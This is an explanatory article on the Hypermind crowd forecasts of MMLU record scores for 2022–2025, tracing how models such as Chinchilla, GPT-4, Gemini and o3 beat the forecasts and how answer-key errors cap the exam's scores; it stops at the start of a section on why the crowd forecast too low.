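# The Hypermind forecasts of MMLU scores for 2022–2025 and how they resolved

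## What did the contest ask, and what did the crowd forecast?

In 2021, forecasters on the website Hypermind predicted that the best AI system would score 57.1% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, by 30 June 2022. The best score by that date was 67.5%. In the summer of 2022 they revised their forecast for 2023 to about 72.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, as Jacob Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

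Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, had commissioned the forecasts through his research group, with money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He wanted numerical predictions of how fast AI would improve over the following four years, precise enough to check. He had also helped write the exam.

### The exam

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU because language models (programs that learn to predict text from very large amounts of it) were mastering existing tests too quickly. Top models had passed human level on GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018, within a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time. MMLU therefore focuses on subjects that people have to study, rather than common sense and reading comprehension.

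MMLU covers 57 subjects, including law, astronomy, accounting, moral philosophy and marketing, at levels from elementary school to professional qualification. Students collected the 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

One high-school mathematics question uses three invented units. Four daps equal 7 yaps, 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the candidate must work out how many daps equal 42 baps, choosing from 28, 21, 40 and 30. The answer is 40, because 42 baps equal 70 yaps and 70 yaps equal 40 daps. Most of the exam depends more on knowledge than this. For example, one professional medicine question requires identifying which damaged vessel explains a man's low blood calcium after thyroid surgery.

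A model takes the test by completing text. The prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved examples and ends with the new question. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the most likely letter counts as its answer. Researchers call this few-shot testing, or 5-shot when there are five examples. The model gets no further training for it.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%, less than ten points better than guessing. They estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, the figure almost every later discussion of MMLU uses as the target. Where an exam behind the questions had published results, they used the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, meaning someone who did better than 95% of those who sat it. For the medical licensing exam, that is around 87%. Where no such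 results existed, they made what they call an educated guess. The 89.8% is therefore a partly guessed score for a hypothetical team with a very strong candidate in each of the 57 subjects. An error of two or three points in it matters much more when models approach 90% than when they score 50% or 60%.

When the exam came out, OpenAI's GPT-3 had the best few-shot result, an average of 43.9%. Its scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than chance, and only the version with 175 billion did better. Three flat scores and one jump were a poor basis for extrapolating a trend from model size.

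The paper also gave forecasters reasons for caution, calling it unclear whether making models bigger would be enough. By estimates at the time, a model ten times larger needed about five times as much training data, and people have written far less about obscure branches of learning than about everyday life. Training on specialised material didn't help much either. RoBERTa scored 32.8% on professional law after training on about 2,000 extra law questions, and adding some 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised that only to 36.1%. RoBERTa was tiny compared with GPT-3, so the experiment was weak evidence about large models, but there was little else to go on in 2021.

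### The contest

*Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, Steinhardt's post of 18 August 2021 on the blog Bounded Regret, divides the contest's six questions into two on geopolitics and four on AI capabilities. The geopolitical questions were about the computing power that countries and organisations put into AI experiments. The other four each covered one benchmark, a standard test with a published score. The benchmarks were MMLU; MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions; Something Something v2, which tests the recognition of actions in video; and a version of the image test CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the system. For each benchmark, forecasters had to predict the state of the art, the highest score any eligible system had reached, on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

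Each of the six questions had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four years, for a total of $30,000. The combined prize money rose each year, from $3,000 for the 2022 forecasts to $12,000 for the 2025 forecasts. If Hypermind split each year's money evenly among the questions, the MMLU prize pool was about $500 for 2022 and $2,000 for 2025. Steinhardt counted 60 to 70 participants per benchmark and calculated that the average payout per participant was about $80 for each benchmark, or $20 for each yearly forecast.

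Later accounts are a little unclear about who the forecasters were. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters, meaning generalists with a strong earlier record, and DeepMind's researchers at one point call their prediction the "expert forecast". Hypermind does attract people who forecast for money, mostly on politics and world events, but anyone could take part, and the rules didn't require knowledge of machine learning.

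Hypermind asked each participant for a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely they thought each possible score was. The site limited how wide this curve could be. It then combined the curves and displayed a single figure for the whole crowd, which different writers have called a point estimate, an average or a median.

Forecasting platforms typically pay by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating exactly what they believe. Suppose the question is whether the best score will stay below 60%, and the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and says so can expect a penalty of 0.21. Stating 100% would raise the expected penalty to 0.30, because there is a 30% chance of being wrong and losing a full point. Stating 50% would raise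 it to 0.25.

In general, for a belief p and a stated probability q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only q, and the right-hand side is smallest when q equals p. The same idea extends to a whole curve, which can be treated as a long list of yes-or-no predictions (below 50%, below 51%, below 52% and so on), with the penalties for each added together. The forecaster still does best by submitting an honest curve. One who draws it too narrow, out of bravado or carelessness, receives a large penalty when the answer falls outside it.

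### What counted as an answer

Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a later set of questions on a rival forecasting site, reprints Hypermind's rules for determining the correct answers. The answer for each year was the highest MMLU score that an eligible model had achieved by 30 June. A model did not have to be released to the public, but it was ineligible if its makers had trained it specifically on data from MMLU. The score could be reported in a paper, including a preprint, or in an official announcement from a company laboratory, such as a post on its research blog. In doubtful cases the organisers would defer to the public MMLU leaderboard.

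Two features of these rules affect what a sensible forecast looks like. First, forecasters were predicting a record, which cannot fall, so the existing best score is the minimum. A single strong model from any laboratory in the world is enough to raise it. Second, the rules did not limit a model's size, its cost or how its makers prompted it. They banned training on MMLU data, which was the most obvious shortcut, but allowed every other way of raising a score.

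### Where the record stood in 2021

Accounts of the contest start from different scores, which affects how bold the crowd's forecast looks. Planned Obsolescence describes the forecasters as predicting a rise from 44%. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good track record who entered the contest and published his predictions, gave the state of the art as 49.8%. Steinhardt's 2022 copy of the leaderboard includes a score of 53.9%. The figures differ mainly because they belong to different systems, some of which were fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further on a narrower set of examples after learning from general text.

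| Score | System | Fine-tuned? |
|---|---|---|
| 43.9% | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | No, few-shot |
| 48.9% | UnifiedQA, 11 billion parameters | Yes, on other question-answering datasets |
| 49.8% | No matching system; Lifland's figure for the state of the art | Probably 48.9% with two digits swapped |
| 53.9% | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Yes |

UnifiedQA is the most likely official starting point. It met the eligibility rule because its developers had trained it on question-answering sets that did not include MMLU. It also beat the few-shot GPT-3 with far fewer parameters. The fine-tuned GPT-3 may not have qualified. Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned some smaller models partly on MMLU's own practice questions, and if they fine-tuned GPT-3 the same way, the rules excluded its 53.9% score.

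The crowd forecast 57.1% for June 2022, which was 13.2 points above few-shot GPT-3, 8.2 above UnifiedQA, and 3.2 above fine-tuned GPT-3. UnifiedQA seems the fairest baseline, and by that measure the crowd forecast a fairly modest gain for the period of about ten months between the contest and the first deadline.

### The forecasts

The crowd's forecasts for the first two years are still in print because DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, compared its own models with them. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on its model Gopher, lists them next to the MMLU scores of Gopher and earlier systems, describing them as the average prediction of 73 forecasters as of September 2021. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper on the later model Chinchilla, repeats both forecasts.

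| State of the art on | 2021 crowd forecast |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | 57.1% |
| 30 June 2023 | 63.4% |
| 30 June 2024 | not found |
| 30 June 2025 | not found |

Hypermind's dashboard showed the crowd's forecasts for 2024 and 2025, but neither DeepMind paper includes them in its MMLU table, and no written figure for either year turned up elsewhere.

The forecasters expected about 8 points of progress in the first ten months, counting from UnifiedQA, and 6.3 points in the year after that, which suggests they had in mind a steady climb that slows a little. At the later pace, the record would have reached the expert estimate of 89.8% in the autumn of 2027. The same crowd expected gains to grow every year on MATH, where the best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of the problems. It forecast 12.7% for 2022, then 21%, 31% and 52% for the following three years. The difference is defensible, because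 scores on a new and very hard test often start near zero and then rise quickly, whereas systems were already halfway up the scale on MMLU. Still, 63.4% is far below any ceiling, and nothing about the exam itself required progress to slow there.

Steinhardt wrote in August 2021 that the crowd projected faster progress than he would have expected, both in mathematics and in the broad specialised knowledge that MMLU tests, and that he now expected more from the next four years of AI than he had before. The MATH forecast surprised him most, and Planned Obsolescence also notes that the crowd forecast faster progress there than he did. He did not publish his own MMLU forecast that year, so we can't tell how far below the crowd's it would have been. His reaction is still informative because he had helped to write the exam and knew how badly most models did on it.

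Lifland bet against the crowd, predicting slower progress on every question about the speed of AI, including MMLU. He said he disagreed less on MMLU than on MATH, which he thought extremely hard. Steinhardt had moved his own expectations towards the forecasts, and Lifland thought he was deferring too much to a crowd that anyone could join. Lifland also saw little on the question pages to show how the others had reached their numbers. He blamed the prize pool, since competitors sharing a fixed sum have no reason to help each other, but he posted links to his own reasoning under each question.

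## How did Chinchilla, PaLM and GPT-4 beat the forecasts for 2022 and 2023?

The crowd expected the record MMLU score to be 57.1% in June 2022. DeepMind's Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, beat that forecast about ten weeks after the contest closed. It was published on 8 December 2021 and scored 60.0% with five examples in the prompt.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

Gopher has 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-3, and both models were trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Gopher's 16.1-point gain over GPT-3 is large for that difference in size, and *Scaling Language Models* also credits the training text. DeepMind had collected 2.35 billion documents, filtered out repetitive and low-quality ones, and drawn 27% of what it used from books, compared with 16% for GPT-3. The collection dates from November 2020, so part of what beat the forecast already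 existed when the forecasters made their predictions.

DeepMind trained smaller models, with up to 7.1 billion parameters, on the same text to measure the effect of size alone. Gopher's lead over them was largest in subjects such as medicine, science and the humanities. Size helped much less in mathematics and logic, and Gopher did worse than a smaller model on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions. DeepMind concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical reasoning.

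Less than four months later, on 29 March 2022, DeepMind reported that Chinchilla scored 67.5% (one table in the paper has 67.6%). Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as it used for Gopher. The two models needed about the same compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations in training. A common rule of thumb is that compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with a quarter of the parameters can train on four times as much text with the same compute.

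Why was that a better use of the budget? *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* describes more than 400 training runs on smaller models, which DeepMind used to work out the best split between size and text. One of its three methods fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from limited training text. When compute is fixed, a bigger model reduces the first term but leaves less compute for training text, which increases the second. The loss is lowest when αA/Nᵅ equals βB/Dᵝ, because a small shift either way then gains nothing. Gopher was far from this point, with too many parameters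 and too little text for its compute budget.

All three methods implied that model size and training text should grow at roughly the same rate. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should make its model about 3.2 times larger and use about 3.2 times as much text. In an influential 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model 5.5 times larger with only 1.8 times the text for the same increase in compute, and most large models of the time had used roughly 300 billion tokens whatever their size.

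The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla is imperfect because DeepMind also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, and the way text is split into tokens, which helped with mathematics and chemistry. It also had only these two comparable runs at full scale. Still, Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects, tied on two and did worse on four (college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios). It scored above 90% on four subjects, including US foreign policy, where GPT-3 had scored 69%.

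The 2022 question resolved at 67.5%, Chinchilla's score, which was 10.4 points above the crowd's forecast. The crowd had expected the record to rise 8.2 points from UnifiedQA's 48.9%, but it rose 18.6. The result also fell outside the crowd's 90% credible interval, the range the forecasters collectively gave a 90% chance of containing the answer. Steinhardt placed it in the far tail of their distribution. The record was already 4.1 points above the crowd's 2021 forecast for June 2023, with a year to go.

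### Was the 2022 answer too low?

PaLM, a much larger Google model with 540 billion parameters, complicates that resolution. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced it in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* on 4 April, within a week of Chinchilla. Their announcement compares PaLM with earlier models on 29 English language tests but gives no MMLU score. Google's *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (October 2022) lists PaLM's MMLU score as 69.3% with five examples.

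If Google had reported the 69.3% score by 30 June, the question should have resolved to it, and the crowd's forecast would have been off by 12.2 points. The timing is uncertain, but two papers from June 2022, both with Google authors, suggest that the score wasn't public yet.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) compares Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training in mathematics, with other models on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. It lists Chinchilla's 54.9% as the best published result, although its own test of PaLM gave 58.7%. It cites the original PaLM paper for PaLM's results on a different mathematics test, but not for the 58.7%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a study of abilities that appear only in large models, uses PaLM's results on a vocabulary test,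 but its MMLU data covers only GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla.

So 67.5% was probably the right answer under the rules. An MMLU score for PaLM dated before July 2022 would make the right answer higher and the crowd's error larger.

Wei and colleagues put PaLM's training compute at about five times Chinchilla's. By the rule of thumb above, that implies PaLM was trained on roughly 770 billion tokens.

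| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.5% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | about 770 billion | 1.4 | 69.3% |

Google used five times as much compute to train PaLM as DeepMind used for Chinchilla, and PaLM scored 1.8 points higher on MMLU. DeepMind's estimates imply that a model with 520 billion parameters should be trained on 11 trillion tokens, about fourteen times as many as PaLM had. Anyone who accepted those estimates in the spring of 2022 had reason to expect that the compute used for PaLM could train a much better model without any new ideas.

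### The revised forecast for 2023

After the first result, Hypermind's forecasters could update their predictions for the later years. In mid-July 2022, four weeks before the 2023 question closed, their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, 9.1 points above their 2021 forecast for the same date. Most of that increase only accounted for Chinchilla's score. The forecasters now expected the record to rise by 5.0 points between June 2022 and June 2023, compared with the 6.3 points they had expected in 2021, even though progress over the past year had been faster than they predicted.

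While the question was still open, Steinhardt said publicly that he thought 72.5% was too low. His main reason was Minerva, which Google had released on 30 June, the day of the first deadline.

Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics. Many earlier collections of web text had lost their formulas in cleaning, but Google took care to keep them in this one. Minerva also used chain-of-thought, writing out its intermediate steps before answering instead of only picking a letter. One of MMLU's college physics questions asks what fraction of a rolling disk's kinetic energy is rotational. Minerva calculated the energy of the disk's forward motion, ½Mv², and of its rotation, ¼Mv², and from these got one third.

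The last factor was majority voting. Google had Minerva answer each MMLU question 16 times, with some randomness, and took the most common answer. If the model picks the right option 45% of the time and spreads its other answers over the three wrong ones, a single attempt will usually fail, but the right option will usually win the vote. Voting can also hurt when the model favours a particular wrong answer. Overall, Lewkowycz and colleagues found that it raised Minerva's score on the science and mathematics subjects from 63.9% with one attempt to 75.0%.

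Those subjects make up 19 of MMLU's 57. Steinhardt asked what would happen if one system could match Minerva on them and Chinchilla on everything else. Chinchilla had scored 54.9% on the 19 subjects, so the gain to the overall average would be

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points,

which would lift the record from 67.5% to 74.2%. The published results of two existing models therefore already implied a score 1.7 points above the crowd's median for the following summer, before anyone had built anything better.

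However, nobody had combined the two. Chinchilla belonged to DeepMind and Minerva to Google, both part of Alphabet, but combining them would probably have required training a new model. Steinhardt put the chance of that happening within the year at about 65%. The sum also depends heavily on voting, which the rules allowed. With Minerva's single-attempt score of 63.9%, the gain is only 3.0 points and the total is 70.5%, below the crowd's figure.

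The calculation can also be done using only Google's models, because Google had published PaLM's overall score by October. Replacing PaLM's 58.7% on the science and mathematics subjects with Minerva's 75.0% adds 5.4 points to PaLM's overall 69.3%, for a total of 74.7%. The two calculations give nearly the same answer, so the argument against 72.5% looks fairly solid. However, it was an argument about the minimum to expect, and was far from a prediction of what came next.

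### Flan-PaLM

In October 2022, two months after the question closed, Google's Flan-PaLM reached 75.2%. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction fine-tuning, in which researchers rewrite many existing language tasks as instructions with correct responses and train the model further on the mixture. A translation dataset, for instance, becomes a series of requests to translate a sentence. Wei and colleagues explain that this is meant to make a model respond properly to instructions for tasks it was not trained on. Google used 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets for Flan-PaLM, according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024).

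Training on other tasks can help a model with a multiple-choice exam even if it teaches the model no law or chemistry. A model that has only learned to continue text may have the relevant knowledge and still fail to treat the prompt as a question that needs the right answer, and the training can fix some of this. Flan-PaLM scored 5.9 points above the score listed for PaLM.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists Flan-PaLM's 75.2% as a 5-shot result, under a heading that includes models tuned for particular benchmarks. Hypermind's rules would not have excluded Flan-PaLM for instruction fine-tuning on other tasks. Its eligibility didn't matter, because a higher score was published before the deadline.

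Google tried another low-compute improvement the same month. It trained PaLM further, adding only 0.1% to the original compute, on tasks that included filling in missing stretches of text. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* reports that the resulting model, U-PaLM, scored 70.7%. That was below the crowd's median forecast for 2023, which Flan-PaLM beat by 2.7 points with eight months left.

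### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5, the previous model in the series. GPT-4's score was 11.2 points above Flan-PaLM's and only 3.4 points below the estimate of expert accuracy.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on MMLU in the ordinary 5-shot format. It used chain-of-thought for a set of school mathematics problems but not for MMLU, so the score didn't depend on the techniques that had helped Minerva so much. OpenAI tested the base model, before the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant, so that training didn't contribute to the score either. On a separate set of human exams, OpenAI found that the base model and the finished assistant did equally well on multiple-choice questions.

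The remaining explanation is GPT-4's original training, but OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about it. The company withheld the model's size, compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Steinhardt thinks most of the gain came from scaling up, with a better balance between model size and the amount of training text than PaLM had. This fits the Chinchilla results and the plain test conditions, but nobody outside OpenAI could check how much of the gain came from size, the amount of text or the quality of the text.

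MMLU's questions came from free websites, so it is reasonable to worry that GPT-4, like any model trained on a large part of the web, might have memorised them. OpenAI checked its training data for test questions on every benchmark it reported. It also tested GPT-4 on machine translations of MMLU in 26 languages. In 24 of them, including languages with relatively little text online, such as Welsh and Latvian, GPT-4 beat the best English score of any earlier model it was compared with. Memorising the English wording of a question would be of limited use in answering a translated version. GPT-4 may still have learned some answers from the original pages, but the translation results make memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of the jump.

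Before training finished, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its results on most of a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth. OpenAI published no such prediction for MMLU, and cautioned in the GPT-4 Technical Report that some abilities remain hard to predict. So a developer can forecast a model's general skill at predicting text very closely and still have little idea what it will score on a particular exam.

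No eligible system had a higher reported score than GPT-4's 86.4% by 30 June 2023, so the question resolved at that figure. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* records the same result. Steinhardt thought better prompting would probably have raised GPT-4's score further, but nobody had formally reported an MMLU result using better prompting by the deadline.

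| Forecast | Crowd's figure | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2021, for June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points |
| Made in 2021, for June 2023 | 63.4% | 86.4% | 23.0 points |
| Revised in 2022, for June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 points |

The first and last rows give the fairest comparison, because the crowd made both forecasts less than a year before the deadline, and the second forecast was worse. The outcome again fell far outside the range the forecasters had thought plausible, even though they had seen the previous year's result. They expected the best system's error rate to fall from 32.5% to 27.5% over the year, but it fell to 13.6%.

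## What happened to the forecasts for 2024 and 2025?

Under Hypermind's rules, the best MMLU score was probably 91.7% on 30 June 2024 and 93.3% on 30 June 2025. Both figures are inferred from what the laboratories reported, because no official answer for either year seems to be public. Steinhardt reviewed the forecasts for 2022 and 2023 but doesn't appear to have published a review since. Metaculus had a question with the same rules, but the only final result it shows is 86.4%, for 2023. Hypermind owed prizes for both years, so it may have settled on answers without publicising them.

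### The record in June 2024

Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with a score of 90.04%, the first above the 89.8% estimate of expert accuracy. However, Google's *Gemini* (2023) also gives a score of 83.7% in the ordinary 5-shot format, 2.7 points below GPT-4's.

The higher figure came from a more elaborate form of the majority voting that had helped Minerva. Gemini Ultra wrote out 32 chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them ended in the same answer, that answer counted. If not, Google ignored them all and used the answer the model rated most probable without writing out any reasoning. For example, if the cut-off were 20, B would count if 24 chains ended in it, but not if only 14 did, even if B were still the most common answer.

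Google chose the cut-off using MMLU's validation questions, a small set separate from the test. Hypermind's rules excluded models trained on MMLU data, but choosing a cut-off doesn't change the model, so the 90.04% score probably qualified. Google also said it had searched its training text for test questions and removed any it found.

This method raised Gemini Ultra's score by 6.3 points. When Google tried it on GPT-4, the score rose by only 0.9 points, from 86.4% to 87.29%. Microsoft soon got a higher score from GPT-4 with Medprompt, a prompting method from its research on medical exams that combines the answers from several calls to the model. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reports 89.1% with five calls and 89.56% with 20. An extended version, which also used simpler prompts and weighed the model's confidence in each candidate answer, reached 90.10%. Microsoft says the work took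 a couple of days.

Microsoft presented 90.10% as a new record, but its lead over Gemini Ultra was 0.06 points, or fewer than ten questions. If MMLU's roughly 15,000 questions are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, the standard error of a 90% score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 15,000) ≈ 0.24 points,

about four times the lead. The larger gain, from 86.4% to 90.10%, does matter. It supports Steinhardt's view that better prompting would probably have raised the 2023 answer, although Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, after that year's deadline.

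Two higher scores followed before the end of June 2024. Epoch AI's *Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024)* gives 14 May as that model's release date. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 1.5 Pro is now the most capable LLM on the market*, Google reported that it scored 85.9% in the 5-shot format and 91.7% with majority voting. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Models* lists the 85.9% but no score with voting, so the 91.7% relies on a news report. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* lists scores of 88.7% in the 5-shot format, 90.4% in the 5-shot format with chain-of-thought, and 88.3% with chain-of-thought and no examples.

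| Model | Plain 5-shot | Highest reported score | Method for the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 86.4% | 90.10% | Extended Medprompt |
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.04% | 32 chains of reasoning, with a fallback |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 85.9% | 91.7% | Majority vote |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.7% | 90.4% | Chain-of-thought with five examples |

The rules allowed any prompting method, so the answer for 2024 is 91.7%, or 90.4% if The Decoder is excluded as a source. Counting only plain 5-shot results would misapply the rules, but it better shows how much the models themselves had improved. The 5-shot record rose from GPT-4's 86.4% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 88.7%, a gain of 2.3 points in fifteen months.

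### The record in June 2025

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful attempts) to reason at length before answering. The model now used chain-of-thought whatever prompt the tester chose. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists MMLU scores of 92.3% for o1-preview, an early version, and 90.8% for o1, both from single attempts.

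Those two figures are probably swapped. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of its testing code and results, lists 90.8% for o1-preview and 91.8% for o1. Whichever model scored 92.3%, OpenAI had reported that score through an official channel nine months before the 2025 deadline. A separate Metaculus question about which laboratory would have the publicly available model with the highest MMLU score on 1 January 2025 resolved to OpenAI.

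The 93.3% score came from o3, a later reasoning model, at its high setting for reasoning effort. It scored 92.9% at the default setting and 92.8% at the low one, so extra reasoning made little difference to its score. The entry in *simple-evals* has no date, and OpenAI stopped adding new results in July 2025, just after the 30 June deadline. Since OpenAI had released o3 in April, the score was probably public by the deadline. If it wasn't, the best score found for 2025 is 92.3%.

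A one-point uncertainty is small for MMLU results. In June 2024, Anthropic cited a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o from OpenAI's test suite, when only the May version of the model existed. The suite's final table lists 87.2% for that version. So OpenAI's published score for the same model changed by 1.5 points, in a format with no examples and no voting. OpenAI warns in the suite that results are sensitive to prompting.

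### How the forecasts did

Without the Hypermind crowd's forecasts for 2024 and 2025, we can only guess at its error for those years. If the crowd had extended the 6.3-point annual gain in its 2021 forecasts, it would have predicted about 70% for 2024 and 76% for 2025, which would have been about 22 and 17 points too low. Extending the 2022 update's forecasts by their annual gain of 5.0 points gives 77.5% for 2024 and 82.5% for 2025. GPT-4 had beaten all four figures by March 2023.

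Metaculus's forecasts for both years did much better. In July 2022, when the record was 67.5%, the median Metaculus forecasts were 88% for June 2024 and 93% for June 2025. By August 2023, when GPT-4's result was known, the median for 2024 had risen to 90.2%.

| | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus median, July 2022 | 88% | 93% |
| Metaculus median, August 2023 | 90.2% | not found |
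| Most likely answer under the rules | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| Answer without the less certain score | 90.4% | 92.3% |

The median 2022 forecast for 2025 was within a point of the result on either reading. It implied a rise of 25.5 points in three years, and the record score rose by 25.8. The forecast for 2024 was less accurate. It was 3.7 points too low if the result was 91.7%, and 2.4 points too low if it was 90.4%.

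The prompting method could even change whether a forecast was too high or too low. The August 2023 forecast was 1.5 points too low against Gemini 1.5 Pro's 91.7%, but it would have been 1.5 points too high if only plain 5-shot scores had counted. Forecasting the record therefore also meant forecasting how much effort laboratories would put into prompting.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate forecasting contest from 2022, has officially resolved its own MMLU question. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the tournament's organisers, describes the score as significantly higher than participants expected.

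### Errors in the answer key

Scores clustered just above 90% partly because some of MMLU's questions have no sound answer. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024) estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. The estimate is based on 5,700 questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects, which 14 experts checked and traced to their original sources where possible.

The experts looked for unclear questions or options, questions with no correct option or more than one, and questions where the key marks the wrong option. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there. In college chemistry, some multi-line questions had been split in the wrong place, so part of the question became option A and the real option D was lost. In one formal logic question, the key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, though they mean the same thing. Virology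 was the worst subject. Of the questions checked, 57% had errors, and in roughly a third the key was wrong.

More than 9% of the checked questions had errors, but the estimate for the full exam is lower. Gema and colleagues checked 100 questions from each subject, which gave small subjects as much weight as large ones, so they had to correct for subject size. For example, if one subject had 100 questions and a 57% error rate, and another had 1,500 questions and a 10% error rate, the plain average would be 33.5%, but only 207 of the 1,600 questions, or 12.9%, would be flawed.

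The effect on a model's score depends on how often it happens to match the key on flawed questions. If *e* is the share of flawed questions, *a* is the model's accuracy on sound ones and *g* is how often it matches the key on flawed ones, then

score = a(1 − e) + ge.

A model that answered every sound question correctly would score 93.5% if it never matched the answer key on the flawed ones, and 95.1% if it matched the key on a quarter of them, as random guessing would. If o3 also matched the key on a quarter of the flawed questions, its score of 93.3% means it answered about 98% of the sound ones correctly.

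The same calculation for GPT-4's 86.4% gives about 90.7% on sound questions. Going by the published scores, the best system's error rate halved between 2023 and 2025, from 13.6% to 6.7%. On sound questions it would have fallen by almost four fifths, from about 9.3% to 2.0%, although part of that improvement comes from o3's use of written reasoning.

The ceiling is approximate because nobody knows *g* precisely. Models generally did worse on flawed questions, but in professional law and formal logic they did as well or better. Gema and colleagues think this may be a sign of memorisation, since a model has little other reason to reproduce a wrong answer in the key. That is plausible for formal logic, but some of the law cases can be explained without memorisation. The law exam often fails to say which country's law applies, which counts as a flaw, but a model that assumes American law will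 usually give the expected answer.

The 6.49% is also uncertain. Three annotators compared judgements on whether questions had errors in five of the subjects. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic. Still, errors clearly affected scores in the worst subjects. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on virology as a whole but between 86% and 93% on its sound questions alone, so most of their apparent weakness in virology came from faulty questions.

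Some other changes in the comparison can't be due to the answer key. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when the flawed questions were left out. Removing those questions could lower the score that much only if they made up more than four fifths of the test. A difference in how the tests were run is a much more likely cause.

A ceiling near 95% on MMLU scores makes errors in forecasts for later dates look small. Someone who expected AI to master the exam by 2024 and someone who expected it a year later could both sensibly have predicted about 93% for June 2025. Metaculus's accuracy for that date is therefore weaker evidence of good timing than it looks, although predicting any score above the expert estimate was somewhat bold in 2022. The ceiling also makes forecasts that were far too low look better. The Hypermind extrapolation from 2021 is off by less in 2025 than in 2024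 only because the record had almost no room left to rise.

### MMLU in 2026

MMLU is now of little use for comparing the best models. This was already visible in *simple-evals*, where the MMLU score rose by 4.6 points between GPT-4o's August 2024 version and o3 at its high setting, from 88.7% to 93.3%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose by 30.3 points, from 53.1% to 83.4%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which probably held the MMLU record in June 2024, is now 181st of 248 models in Epoch AI's ranking by general capability. Because it had already scored 91.7% on MMLU, no later model could beat it there by more than 8.3 points.

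Researchers have written harder exams for the strongest models, but MMLU can still separate small models from large ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 68.4% with 8 billion parameters, 82.0% with 70 billion and 88.6% with 405 billion.

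## Why was the crowd too low, and did others do better?

### The limit on width

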